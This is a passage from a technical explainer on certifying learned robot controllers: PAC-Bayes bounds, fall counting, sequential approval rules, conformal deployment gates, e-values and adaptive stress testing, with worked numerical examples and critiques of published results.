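B_t = E_t + κB_(t−1)

is an upper bound on the new predictor's loss. The first bound, B₁, is an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. Tasdighi and colleagues set κ to 1/2.

Each E_t must be computed from samples that its own prior has not used, namely portion t and later portions. Samples from the last portion can therefore contribute to every step. Early samples also contribute through the early bounds, whereas a single data-informed prior would leave them out of the bound. The excess loss can also be easier to bound than the loss, because two similar predictors tend to make errors on the same samples, so much of the variation cancels.

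The excess loss ranges from −1/2 to 1, not from 0 to 1. A kl bound is tightest near the ends of the range, but an excess loss near zero is a third of the way along it. Statisticians therefore split the excess into a positive and a negative part and bound each separately.

Each step halves the weight of the previous bound, so by the sixth step B₁ counts for only 1/32. A high first bound can therefore still lead to a low final one. In the invented example, if B₁ is 28 percent and every E_t is 2 percent, the successive bounds are 28, 16, 10, 7, 5.5 and 4.75 percent.

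More steps would not bring the bound below 4 percent. With κ = 1/2 and a constant E, the recursion settles at 2E, because the allowance for chance in each step carries over at half weight into the next. In this example, the single data-informed prior still gives a lower bound, at 3.9 percent. The six-step recursion would beat it only if the engineer could bring each E_t below about 1.6 percent. Whether recursion tightens a certificate is an empirical question that depends on how much each new portion of data improves the predictor.

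### From a trained policy to a certificate

The procedure of Tasdighi and colleagues has four steps:

1. Train a policy with REDQ (randomized ensembled double Q-learning). This actor-critic algorithm trains a group of critics, updates them many times for each step of experience, and computes its targets from the lowest of a few critics picked at random.
2. Freeze the policy.
3. Run it for 100 validation rollouts.
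4. Fit Bayesian neural networks that predict the policy's return, and compute a PAC-Bayes bound on their squared error.

The networks in the last step are new and are not used to control the robot, so the accuracy of their return predictions does not affect its behavior.

The experiment covered five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine, including the one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid. Each robot had policies at three skill levels, from starter to expert, with five training seeds per level, for a total of 75 policies. All the certificates used δ = 0.025, or 97.5 percent confidence. Another 100 rollouts of each policy provided a fresh estimate of the prediction error for judging how tight a bound is.

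The design is strong because its data come from the frozen policy rather than from its training, and because the range of skill levels shows whether the method works only for highly skilled controllers. However, the extra rollouts come from the same simulator as the first hundred, so they can show that an unlucky sample made a certificate too low, but not whether the certificate would hold on a physical robot.

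### Whether recursion helps

Tasdighi and colleagues obtained their certificates with the recursive method, but a tight certificate alone doesn't show that recursion made it tight. A single data-informed prior might give an equally tight or tighter bound, as it does in the invented example. Computing both bounds from the same rollouts would show which is tighter.

An engineer can compute two bounds at δ/2 each and report the smaller, without deciding in advance which will be lower. In the invented example, this adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to a numerator of 59. Reporting the smaller of two bounds without dividing δ is not valid.

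The recursion can also produce a limit above 1, because it adds two bounds without capping the sum. The loss can't exceed 1, so such a limit is easy to recognize as uninformative.

### Predictable falls

Even a very tight certificate of this type is of limited use for judging malfunction, because its loss is the squared error of a prediction. Suppose two robots have returns scaled from 0 to 1. The first falls in every rollout, always in much the same way, and its returns have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Always predicting 0.1 gives an expected squared error of 0.0001. The second never falls, but its speed varies with the floor, and its returns are spread evenly between 0.6 and 1. If the network can't tell the floors apart, its expected squared error is about 0.013. Measured this way, the risk is more than 100 times lower for the robot that always falls.

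Using time steps as samples makes this worse, because a fall ends a rollout early and a shorter rollout supplies fewer samples. Suppose 90 of 100 rollouts last 1,000 steps and the other ten end in a fall after 50. The failed rollouts supply 500 of the 90,500 steps, or about 0.6 percent. A network could be wrong on all 500 steps and barely raise its average error, even though the robot fell in a tenth of its rollouts.

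The certificate does support some conclusions about return. The average return can't differ from the average prediction by more than the square root of the expected squared error, so a bound of 0.039 puts the two averages within 0.2 of each other. An engineer could also use the network as a monitor that switches to the fallback controller when the predicted return drops. The bound would give some assurance that the predictions are accurate on average, but a monitor matters most in rare states, where an average is least informative.

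Using the prediction error to bound the frequency of falls requires a further assumption. If every fall made the return differ from its prediction by at least 0.5, then at most 0.039/0.25, or 16 percent, of the sampled steps could precede a fall. But the better a network learns to recognise an approaching fall, the more accurately it predicts the low return, so its errors become less informative about falls.

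### Neighbouring time steps

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound requires independent samples, but successive steps of one rollout are highly dependent. Tasdighi and colleagues therefore keep only every third or fifth step, which leaves roughly 33,000 or 20,000 samples from 100 rollouts of 1,000 steps. Thinning weakens the dependence, but even a gap of five steps is short compared with the time over which a return accumulates.

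The discounted returns from two nearby steps share most of their rewards. If rewards varied independently from step to step, returns k steps apart would have a correlation of γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the correlation would be 0.97 at three steps and 0.95 at five, and it would take about 300 steps to fall below 0.05. Real rewards are also correlated, since a stumble lowers several in a row.

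If the prediction errors follow a bell curve and have that same correlation, 10,000 squared errors taken five steps apart estimate their average about as precisely as 500 independent ones. Using 500 instead of 10,000 in the invented example raises the bound from 3.9 to about 16.5 percent. This is a rough correction and not a theorem, but it indicates how much of the bound's tightness could come from treating correlated samples as independent.

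It is safer to treat each rollout as one sample, with its average error as the loss, because every rollout starts afresh. Half of the 100 rollouts are set aside for the prior, so N is 50, and the same KL divergence of 50 now gives a bound of 71 percent. Refitting the network to keep it closer to its prior would lower the bound, but 50 samples can't support much fitting.

Other researchers have tried to change the theorem instead of the data. According to the abstract of *Pac-bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025), the sequential data in reinforcement learning break the independence assumptions behind classical bounds. The paper presents a new PAC-Bayes bound to help overcome this, and an algorithm, PB-SAC, that optimises the bound during training to guide exploration. It reports informative certificates for modern algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic and competitive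 performance on several control tasks. A bound built for dependent data is a better foundation than thinning, but a certificate for falls would still need a loss that counts them.

### Counting falls in the same 100 rollouts

There is a much simpler way to use the 100 rollouts, which is to record whether the robot fell in each. The policy is already frozen, so nobody is choosing among candidates and the KL penalty disappears, as does the 2√N. For a fixed policy, the kl bound becomes

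kl(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n,

where p̂ is the share of n rollouts that ended in a fall. With no falls, the left side is −ln(1 − p) and the result is identical to the zero-failure bound. With falls, the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is somewhat tighter. For 100 rollouts at δ = 0.025 the limits on the failure probability are as follows.

| Falls in 100 rollouts | Exact bound | kl bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
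| 1 | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 20.0% |

The kl bound is still useful when the loss is a matter of degree, such as the share of a rollout that the robot spends above its speed limit. An average loss of 0.10 over 100 rollouts gives an upper limit of 0.20 on the expected loss. The calculation doesn't require fitting a network or accounting for dependence between time steps.

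These limits look worse than a certificate of a few percent on squared error, but they concern falls, which are what the factory cares about. A limit of 3.6 percent on the failure probability per 50-second rollout allows an average of one fall every 23 minutes. No analysis of the same 100 passes and failures can show that falls are as rare as one every few hundred hours, so the claim that a small number of rollouts is enough, made for prediction error, does not extend to falls.

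It is also unclear why anyone should stop at 100 rollouts in a simulator, where running thousands more takes little effort. The limit makes sense for hardware, where each rollout takes time and each fall may break something.

### Bounding the policy's own cost

PAC-Bayes theory can bound the risk of malfunction directly if the distribution is over policies and the loss measures failure. Majumdar and colleagues did this with a method called PAC-Bayes control, several years before the certificates for actor-critics. Each sample is an environment, meaning everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as an obstacle course, gusts of wind, or an object to pick up. The loss is computed from one rollout in that environment, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If the environments are drawn independently from one distribution, the samples are independent, however closely the time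 steps within a rollout depend on each other.

The method trains a distribution over policies by minimising

average training cost + √([KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)),

which is a looser but more convenient form of the bound. It then computes the final certificate from the kl version. The training environments serve for both purposes, so there is no need to hold any back.

The first test used a simulated ground vehicle that drove at a fixed 2.5 metres a second among 20 to 40 cylinders, steering by distance readings along 20 rays. The policies were 50 hand-specified steering rules, and the prior gave them equal weight. A run had a loss of 1 if the vehicle hit anything within five seconds. The researchers then estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new environments. The bounds hold with 99 percent confidence.

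| Training environments | Certified limit on collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These certificates put tight limits on an important quantity. A fixed policy that collided in 88 of 1,000 fresh environments would get an exact limit of about 11 percent at the same confidence, so reusing the training environments raises the limit by only about one percentage point. The increase is small because the KL divergence can't exceed 3.9 with 50 candidates.

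With 100 environments, Majumdar and colleagues gave the algorithm a larger set of policies to choose from by letting it adjust ten steering parameters freely. The vehicle's true success rate rose from 91.3 to 92.5 percent, but the guaranteed rate fell from 82.2 to 77.6 percent.

They also trained a neural network to choose where a robot arm should grasp an object, given a depth image. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate was 70.6 percent, and the arm picked up 82.0 percent of 1,000 new objects. A network with the same architecture but no PAC-Bayes penalty picked up 78.0 percent, so the penalty did not harm performance here and may have improved it. The guarantee is lower than the measured rate partly because the researchers could not average exactly over all the networks in the posterior, so they sampled 1,000 and added an allowance for sampling error. If the failure rate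 on the training objects was near 18 percent, that allowance accounts for about five points of the gap.

In principle, the rollouts can take place on hardware, and then the certificate needs no simulator. Majumdar and colleagues suggest this for tasks such as grasping, where a failure does no harm. Testing the 50 steering rules in 100 environments would take 5,000 runs of five seconds each, or about seven hours of driving. The grasping example would require trying 1,000 networks on each of 2,000 objects. At ten seconds a grasp, those two million attempts would take one arm about 230 days of continuous operation.

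The guarantee applies to the average over policies drawn from the posterior, so the robot would have to draw a new policy for each rollout for it to hold. If an engineer draws one policy and keeps using it, the guarantee doesn't cover that policy, because an average failure rate of 12 percent could mean that 12 percent of the policies fail every time. Majumdar and colleagues recognise that safety-critical settings may call for a deterministic policy and leave that extension to future work. The engineer can instead test the drawn policy on fresh environments and apply the exact bound to the results.

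### A drone behind a net

The hardware test used a Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that takes off vertically and then flies forward like an aeroplane. Majumdar and colleagues measured how it responded to steering commands, built a simple simulator from those measurements, and trained a distribution over 100 steering rules in 1,000 simulated obstacle courses. The certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6 percent with 99 percent confidence. They flew the drone in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. A flight counted as a success if the drone avoided the obstacles and the net for five seconds at about two metres a second and then landed safely. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

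Two failures in 20 flights is consistent with the certificate but is a weak test of it. A drone with a true failure probability of 25 percent would do at least as well in about 9 percent of such trials, and the exact 95 percent upper limit on the failure probability is 28 percent. The flights also didn't test an onboard obstacle sensor, which is a likely source of trouble. Instead, a motion-tracking system located the drone and the obstacles, and a ground computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

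The theorem itself covers only new courses in the same simulator. Majumdar and colleagues extended it to conditions that differ from training by a limited amount. Let D be the training distribution of environments and D′ the one in service, and suppose that KL(D′‖D) is at most some number B. If c is a valid limit on the failure rate under D, then the limit under D′ is the largest c′ that satisfies

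kl(c′‖c) ≤ B.

In a test of this approach on the ground vehicle, the obstacles' radius was on average 11 centimetres larger in service than in training, which gave B = 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the certified collision rate was 19.7 percent and the estimated true rate was 8.2 percent. Training on the service distribution itself gave a certified rate of 11.0 percent.

More training data would not close that gap. Even if the collision rate in training conditions were known to be exactly 5.6 percent, a shift of this size would allow a rate of 17 percent in service. The total-variation method is looser and would allow about 26 percent for the same B. The researchers could calculate B because they had written both distributions themselves. The factory would have to estimate B for its own floors, loads and lighting, and the 1,000 simulated courses contain no information about those.

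## Statistical rules that approve, reject or withhold a controller

A certificate puts an upper limit on the robot's failure probability, but the factory still has to decide whether to use the controller. If the inspection robot has fallen once in 40 rollouts, the factory could approve the controller, reject it, keep testing or stay with the fallback controller. Several research groups have proposed rules, fixed before the results come in, for choosing among these options.

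### Approving simulated landings

Jiang and Yang require a policy to land safely at least 95 percent of the time. They start from the flat Beta(1, 1) prior, update it after each simulated landing, and calculate

q = P(success probability ≥ 0.95, given the results so far).

The test approves the policy if q reaches 0.95 and rejects it if q falls to 0.05. Otherwise, it continues with another rollout. It makes no decision before the 30th rollout and stops at the 100th, so it can end without approving or rejecting the policy.

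With this prior, after k failures in n rollouts, 1 − q is the chance that a policy with a failure probability of exactly 5 percent would fail k times or fewer in n + 1 rollouts. The rule therefore approves a policy after 58 rollouts with no failures or 92 with one, in each case one rollout fewer than the exact bound requires. A policy with two failures would need 123 rollouts, more than the test allows. Four failures in the first 30 rollouts are enough for rejection.

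Jiang and Yang applied the rule to 12 landing policies, ten from successive stages of training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and two from training with SAC (soft actor-critic). The rule rejected nine within 32 rollouts, left two undecided after 100 and approved one, the SAC policy after 2 million training steps. It did not approve the PPO policy after 10 million steps, which landed safely in 95.7 percent of rollouts. Anyone who simply compared that figure with the requirement would have approved the policy, but q, the probability that it met the requirement, was only 0.57.

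Jiang and Yang report that the SAC policy was approved at rollout 74, which does not fit the rule. With no failures by then, q would have passed 0.95 at rollout 58, and with one failure it would still be only 0.89 at rollout 74. Their final q of 0.9645 for this policy matches 99 safe landings out of 100, but a single failure in 100 rollouts would lead to approval at rollout 58 if it came after that point, or at rollout 92 if it came before. They do not explain the discrepancy.

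The rejections are also surprisingly fast. The rule rejected all five policies with success rates between 87 and 90 percent within 32 rollouts, although a policy that lands safely 89 percent of the time has slightly less than an even chance of rejection in that many. Until someone explains these stopping points, they are a poor guide to how much testing the rule saves.

### Checking after every rollout

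Suppose a policy's true success probability is just under 95 percent. If the team looks at the results once, after 100 rollouts, it approves this policy 3.7 percent of the time. If it checks after every rollout from the 30th on, it approves the policy whenever there is no failure in the first 58 rollouts or just one in the first 92, which happens 7.8 percent of the time. Extending the test to 152 rollouts would raise the chance of approval to 11 percent.

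Each check gives an inadequate policy another chance to pass by luck, and the team stops testing as soon as it passes. The factory's plan to stop at 59 rollouts or go on to 93 had the same fault. With no limit on testing and no option to reject, a policy at exactly 95 percent would certainly be approved eventually, because chance fluctuations would at some point push q above any fixed threshold below 1.

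Many Bayesian statisticians say that checking the data repeatedly does no harm. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) explains in what sense this is right. It discusses simulations in which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder drew the true values from the prior and collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 or he had 25 observations. The stated odds matched how often each hypothesis was true. Likewise, in the landing example, if the success probabilities of candidate policies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, at most 5 percent of approved policies would fall short, however often the team checked the data.

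Training is unlikely to produce such an even spread. Suppose that four in five candidate policies are inadequate and land safely 94 percent of the time, while the rest land safely 99 percent of the time. The rule then approves 4 percent of the inadequate policies and 79 percent of the good ones, so about 17 percent of the policies it approves are inadequate. De Heide and Grünwald conclude that people can fully ignore when the testing stopped only if their prior adequately represents their actual beliefs. A flat prior chosen for convenience doesn't meet that condition.

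Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they have not measured how often their rule approves inadequate policies over many repeated tests. This would take little computation in a simplified simulator.

Rejecting or withholding good policies is the more common error. A policy that lands safely 97 percent of the time comfortably meets the requirement but has only a 28 percent chance of approval within 100 rollouts. Otherwise the test usually ends without a decision, and in a simulator it is sensible to plan a longer one.

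### Conformal prediction

A different approach is to judge a policy by comparing it with many others whose safety is already known. It uses *conformal prediction*, which sets limits on a new observation using the ranks of earlier ones.

Suppose the factory wants a limit on how far the inspection robot will stray from its path in its next rollout. The factory has recorded the largest deviation in each of 99 earlier rollouts. If the next rollout takes place under the same conditions, its largest deviation is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. The factory can therefore set the limit at the 90th smallest of the 99 recorded deviations, and the next rollout has a 90 percent chance of staying within it.

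In general, with K earlier scores and an allowed error rate α, the limit is the score at position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If this position is greater than K, there are too few scores for a finite limit. A 95 percent limit needs at least 19.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes uses of conformal prediction throughout robotics and control. Conformal prediction works whatever the shape of the distribution, provided the scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This condition holds for independent draws from one distribution, but not when scores from dry floors are followed by a score from a wet floor.

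A score can also be a prediction error, such as the difference between the deviation a neural network predicts and the actual deviation. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds however bad the network is, but that a bad network produces limits too wide to be useful.

The 90 percent is an average over possible sets of earlier rollouts as well as over the next rollout. The true chance of staying within the limit varies around 90 percent from one set of 99 to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The 90 percent is also an average over conditions, so the controller could stay within the limit on nearly all dry floors and exceed it on most wet ones.

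### A gate for industrial controllers

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide whether a trained policy should run an industrial plant. It first searches a simulator for the conditions where the policy begins to fail. Each simulated run's score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the share of time outside the plant's limits, a measure of the worst cases and the time taken to recover. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. This is looser than a strict safety condition, because a run can briefly break the limits and still pass.

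A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the score under untried conditions and estimates its own uncertainty, guides the search. The next run uses the conditions x with the highest value of

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x),

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty, and w is high for conditions that are common in service. The weights β and γ set the balance between the terms. The search therefore concentrates on conditions near the border between passing and failing, where the model is uncertain and which the plant will often meet.

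A neural network called the *certifier* then turns the search results into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1. The search deliberately oversamples borderline conditions, so its raw failure rate says little about service. Jang and colleagues therefore calibrate the certifier on about 500 other policies, which they trained with 18 configurations and 28 seeds. They run each one in at least 500 fresh scenarios from the operating distribution and label it unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of them. Each policy's calibration score is

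s = max(0, y − p̂), with y = 1 for an unsafe policy and y = 0 for a safe one.

With α = 0.10, the conformal limit q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. (This q has nothing to do with the q in the landing rule.) The decision for a new policy is then:

| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| p̂ + q ≤ 0.05 | Deploy |
| p̂ > 0.05 | Reject |
| Anything else | Abstain and use the fallback controller |

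The researchers tested the method on a simulated paper mill, where the controller must keep the paper's weight and moisture close to their targets, and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public benchmark that simulates a chemical plant. On average across both, 4.4 percent of the policies that the gate deployed were unsafe (the *false-go rate*). A gate based on an ensemble of neural networks had a rate of 8.6 percent. The method decided whether to deploy or reject 88.6 percent of policies (its *coverage*) and abstained on the rest. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to give every method 85 percent coverage, its false-go rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for an earlier boundary-search method.

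The search took 152 rollouts per policy, compared with 185 for the earlier boundary search and 320 for the ensemble gate. This count excludes calibration, which requires at least 250,000 simulated runs for 500 policies with 500 scenarios each. That many runs are easier to justify for a company that will assess hundreds of similar policies than for one that will deploy a single policy.

A simpler option for that company is to draw all 152 rollouts from the operating distribution and count failures. If at most two rollouts fail, the exact bound supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the tested policy's failure probability is below 5 percent. However, a policy with a true failure probability of 2 percent would pass only 41 percent of the time.

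### What the 10 percent guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues prove that, over random draws of the calibration policies and the new policy,

P(deploy and unsafe) ≤ 0.10.

To prove this, suppose the rule deploys an unsafe policy. Then p̂ is at most 0.05, so the policy's score is at least 0.95. The rule deploys a policy only if q is at most 0.05, so the score is above q. By the ranking argument, this happens at most 10 percent of the time.

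This probability is calculated over all assessed policies, whereas the false-go rate is calculated over deployed policies only. Suppose the gate assesses 1,000 policies and deploys 200, of which 100 are unsafe. The guarantee holds, because the gate has deployed an unsafe policy in 10 percent of all cases, yet half of the deployed policies are unsafe. If the gate deploys a share d of all policies, the guarantee limits the unsafe share of deployed policies to 0.10/d. The value of d can't be read from the coverage, which also includes rejections. Even if all of the 88.6 percent were deployments, the guarantee would permit 11.3 percent of them to be unsafe. The 4.4 percent false-go rate is therefore an experimental result, not a guaranteed limit.

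A plant operator cares more about the share of deployed policies that are unsafe. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) presents a conformal method that controls a similar quantity, the expected proportion of wrong choices among the selected candidates. The paper applies the method to job hiring and drug discovery, where a team also picks a few candidates from a large pool before knowing how they will turn out.

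The condition for deployment raises another problem. Since p̂ can't be negative, the rule can deploy a policy only if q is at most 0.05, which requires that no more than 49 of the 500 calibration scores are above 0.05. Safe policies score 0. An unsafe policy scores 1 − p̂, which is above 0.05 unless its predicted risk is at least 0.95. So the rule can deploy a policy only if no more than 49 unsafe policies in the pool have a predicted risk below 0.95.

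If the whole pool contains 49 unsafe policies or fewer, this condition holds automatically and q is 0. But then fewer than 10 percent of the pool is unsafe to begin with, and a company could deploy every policy without testing and still expect to stay near the 10 percent limit. If the pool contains 150 unsafe policies, the certifier has to give at least 101 of them a predicted risk of 0.95 or more. (A figure near 150 is plausible, since 29.4 percent of the policies deployed in the PPO comparison were unsafe.)

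An accurate estimate of failure probability would not meet that condition. A policy that fails in 10 percent of scenarios is unsafe, but an accurate certifier would give it a p̂ of 0.10 and hence a score of 0.90. Fifty such policies in the pool would raise q to 0.90 or more, and the gate would never deploy anything. The rule can work if p̂ is instead the certifier's confidence that a policy is unsafe, with values near 1 for almost every unsafe policy. But Jang and colleagues also compare p̂ with the 5 percent limit on failure probability, which is a different quantity from that confidence.

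The paper does not report q or the number of unsafe policies in the pool. When q is 0, every policy meets the condition for either deployment or rejection, so the gate never abstains. The gate abstained on 11.4 percent of policies, so if the experiments followed the stated rule, q was above 0 in at least some experiments, whose pools contained at least 50 unsafe policies. The certifier must then have been extremely confident about all but 49 of those unsafe policies.

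A small change would remove this requirement. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to limit the average of any bounded loss that never rises as a threshold becomes stricter. Here the loss would be 1 when the gate deploys an unsafe policy and 0 otherwise. The company would deploy policies with p̂ up to a threshold t, choosing the highest t at which no more than 49 unsafe calibration policies pass. The 10 percent guarantee would be the same, but the certifier would only need to give unsafe policies a higher p̂ than safe ones.

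### One policy or a population

Even with that change, the guarantee would apply to a population of policies, not to the specific one the plant is about to install. It also requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the calibration policies. A team breaks this assumption if it trains 30 policies and submits the one with the highest return. Jang and colleagues list selection bias among the possible violations and describe their grid of training configurations as a practical approximation to an exchangeable pool.

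The labels can also be wrong. A policy with a true failure probability of 6 percent is unsafe because it exceeds the 5 percent limit, but it has about a 20 percent chance of failing in no more than 25 of 500 scenarios and being labelled safe. Policies far from the limit are much less likely to be mislabelled.

Changes in operating conditions had a larger effect. When the conditions differed from the assumed distribution by 10 percent, the false-go rate rose from 4.4 to 7.2 percent, and at 30 percent mismatch it reached 19.4 percent. Regular recalibration reduced this to 9.2 percent. However, recalibration needs labelled results under the new conditions, so someone first has to notice the change and then reproduce it in the simulator or observe it in the plant. Applying the gate to a different kind of plant gave false-go rates of 12 to 15 percent.

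### Abstention and the fallback

A rule that never approves a policy makes no false approvals, so a low error rate means little unless we also know the share of policies that the rule decides on. Abstention clearly contributed to the results of Jang and colleagues, since the false-go rate was 16.4 percent without it.

Whether abstaining makes the plant safer depends on the fallback controller. The fallback in this study uses robust *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans a short way ahead with a model of the plant and allows for errors in that model. In the same experiments, robust MPC had a false-go rate of 11.2 percent, and PID control, the standard feedback method in industry, had a rate of 22.3 percent. The fallback has 15 percent tighter limits, which may help, but the published results don't show that it is safer than the policies it replaces. A company should test its own fallback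 the same way before treating abstention as the safe choice.

Abstention also doesn't show that the policy is bad. The landing policy with a q of 0.57 might well meet its requirement, and a longer test could show that it does. In the industrial gate, more search could change the certifier's prediction, but a company that repeats the search until the gate returns "deploy" would reintroduce the problem of repeated looks.

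### E-values

An *e-value* measures the evidence against a hypothesis and remains valid however often someone checks it. It is like the money a gambler holds after betting against that hypothesis.

Take the hypothesis that the inspection robot falls in at least 5 percent of rollouts. The engineer starts with a capital of 1 and, after each rollout, multiplies it by

1 + λ(0.05 − Z),

where Z is 1 if the robot fell and 0 if it didn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1/0.95, sets the size of the bet. If the true failure probability is p, the average factor is 1 + λ(0.05 − p), which is at most 1 whenever the hypothesis is true. The engineer can't expect to make money unless the robot is better than the hypothesis claims.

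Formally, an e-value is the observed value of a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. To keep the false approval rate at 5 percent or less, the engineer approves the robot when the capital reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

Repeated checks don't invalidate the test because no quitting rule can turn an unfavourable game into a favourable one. Suppose the hypothesis is true and the engineer quits when the capital reaches 20. If it reaches 20 in a share r of all tests, the average final capital is at least 20r. That average can't exceed 1, so r is at most 1/20. This result, *Ville's inequality*, holds even if testing never ends. It also holds when the outcome of one rollout affects the next, as long as the hypothesis sets a minimum risk for each rollout given everything that came before.

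With the largest bet, λ = 1/0.95, the capital reaches 20 after 59 clean rollouts, the same number as for the zero-failure bound, but a single fall reduces it to zero permanently. With a smaller bet of λ = 0.8, the capital can recover from a fall. Each clean rollout multiplies it by 1.04, and each fall multiplies it by 0.24. The table compares the number of rollouts needed for approval.

| Falls so far | Landing rule | Exact bound | E-value with λ = 0.8 |
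|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 59 | 77 |
| 1 | 92 | 93 | 114 |
| 2 | 123 | 124 | 152 |

Unlike the exact bound, the e-value lets the engineer check the results after every rollout and approve the controller as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but it requires 18 to 28 extra rollouts. This matters little in simulation. On hardware, an engineer who expects few surprises may prefer to fix the number of rollouts in advance and check the results once.

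Researchers who compare robot policies have also adopted sequential tests. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a test that lets evaluators stop early without weakening the statistical guarantee. In experiments for *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential testing saved 25 to 35 percent of the evaluations, or about 500 to 700 simulations. Both papers test whether one policy is better than another, which can be much easier to determine than whether either is safe enough.

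### Safety margins learned during operation

Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, apply e-values while a robot is moving. Their robot has a *safety filter*, which changes a policy's commands as little as possible to keep the robot away from obstacles. The filter uses a *control barrier function* h, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. From a model of the robot, the filter predicts h one step ahead and allows only commands that satisfy

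predicted h − c ≥ (1 − γ) × current h.

Here γ, a number up to 1, sets how fast the robot may approach danger, and the margin c allows for errors in the model. A small margin may not cover those errors, but increasing it slows the robot down.

The robot starts with a large margin that engineers know to be safe. After each step, the method records the error, which is how far h fell below its prediction, and updates an e-value for each of several smaller margins. Each e-value measures the evidence against the hypothesis that the error exceeds that margin with a probability of at least α. When the e-value reaches 1/δ, the method certifies the margin. A result that supports a small margin supports every larger one at least as much, so testing many margins doesn't require a higher threshold.

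Trakas and colleagues chose e-values because standard conformal prediction assumes that old and new errors are exchangeable. That assumption fails here because changing the filter's margin changes where the robot goes and therefore which errors occur next. The e-value stays valid, but it shows only that the risk was below α at some moment during the test. Using the margin now requires a limit on how much the risk could have increased since then. Engineers have to set that limit from what they know about the robot and its disturbances, and the guarantee fails if they set it too low.

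A test in a simulated maze used a risk limit of 30 percent at each step and a δ of 20 percent. With the least cautious version of the method, the average margin was 52 percent of the starting margin, and the robot finished in 51.3 seconds instead of 54.4. The estimated risk stayed within the limit in all 200 runs. An adaptive version of conformal prediction, which controls only the average over time, exceeded the limit at some point in 99.5 percent of runs. The e-value method still broke the barrier condition in 7.4 percent of steps, meaning that h fell faster than the filter allows, but the robot did not necessarily hit anything.

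A 30 percent risk per step gives little assurance about a whole run. Trakas and colleagues show that the chance of leaving the safe set within k steps after the earliest possible certificate is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − 0.30)ᵏ.

With δ at 20 percent, this limit passes 100 percent at the fifth step. It is pessimistic, because one error larger than the margin does not necessarily take the robot out of the safe set. But for a rollout of 1,000 steps, the part of the limit that grows with k would fall to 1 percent only if the risk per step were about one in 100,000. To certify a margin at that level with δ at 5 percent, the robot would need about 300,000 steps without an error larger than the margin. At 0.05 seconds a step, that takes just over four hours, about as long as the 299 failure-free rollouts that the zero-failure bound requires for a 1 percent limit.

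## Searching simulations for rare failures

Sampling rollouts from the operating distribution is an inefficient way to study rare failures. If the inspection robot falls once in 10,000 rollouts, engineers have to run about 10,000 to see one fall. Searching the simulator for conditions that make the robot fall may take only a few dozen rollouts.

Finding a fall in simulation doesn't show how often a robot will fall in service. If a search tries 100 oily ramps and the robot falls on 40, then 40 percent is its fall rate on those ramps, not in the factory. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes *falsification*, which means finding any disturbances that cause a failure, as well as finding the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability. The methods it covers treat the controller as a black box and come from optimisation, path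 planning, reinforcement learning and importance sampling.

### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

A falsification search has three parts:

1. Engineers choose which disturbances the search may vary, such as pushes, floor friction and sensor noise.
2. They define a score for how close a rollout came to failure. If the robot counts as fallen when its body drops below 0.48 metres, the score could be its lowest height minus 0.48.
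3. An algorithm tries some disturbances, keeps those with the lowest scores, varies them and tries again. It stops when a score falls below zero or the budget runs out.

Left to itself, such a search may find only that the robot falls when something hits it with the force of a truck. *Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers developed for aircraft collision avoidance and later applied to cars, looks for likely failures instead. It treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which an adversary picks a disturbance at every step and tries to maximise

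Σ log P(disturbance at step t) − penalty.

The penalty applies only if the rollout ends without a failure, and it grows with the distance from failure. If the disturbances are independent, the sum is the log likelihood of the whole sequence. With a large enough penalty, the most likely failing sequence therefore has the highest total.

For example, suppose sideways pushes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 newtons, and the robot falls after either one push of 80 newtons or three of 40. Compared with no push, the single push lowers the log likelihood by 4²/2 = 8, and the three smaller pushes lower it by 3 × 2²/2 = 6. The three pushes are about seven times as likely as the single push (e² = 7.4), so the adversary should choose them.

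The most likely failure is a good place to start debugging, but its likelihood is not the total probability of failure, because thousands of less likely failure sequences may together account for most of the risk.

### Breeding failures from ordinary rollouts

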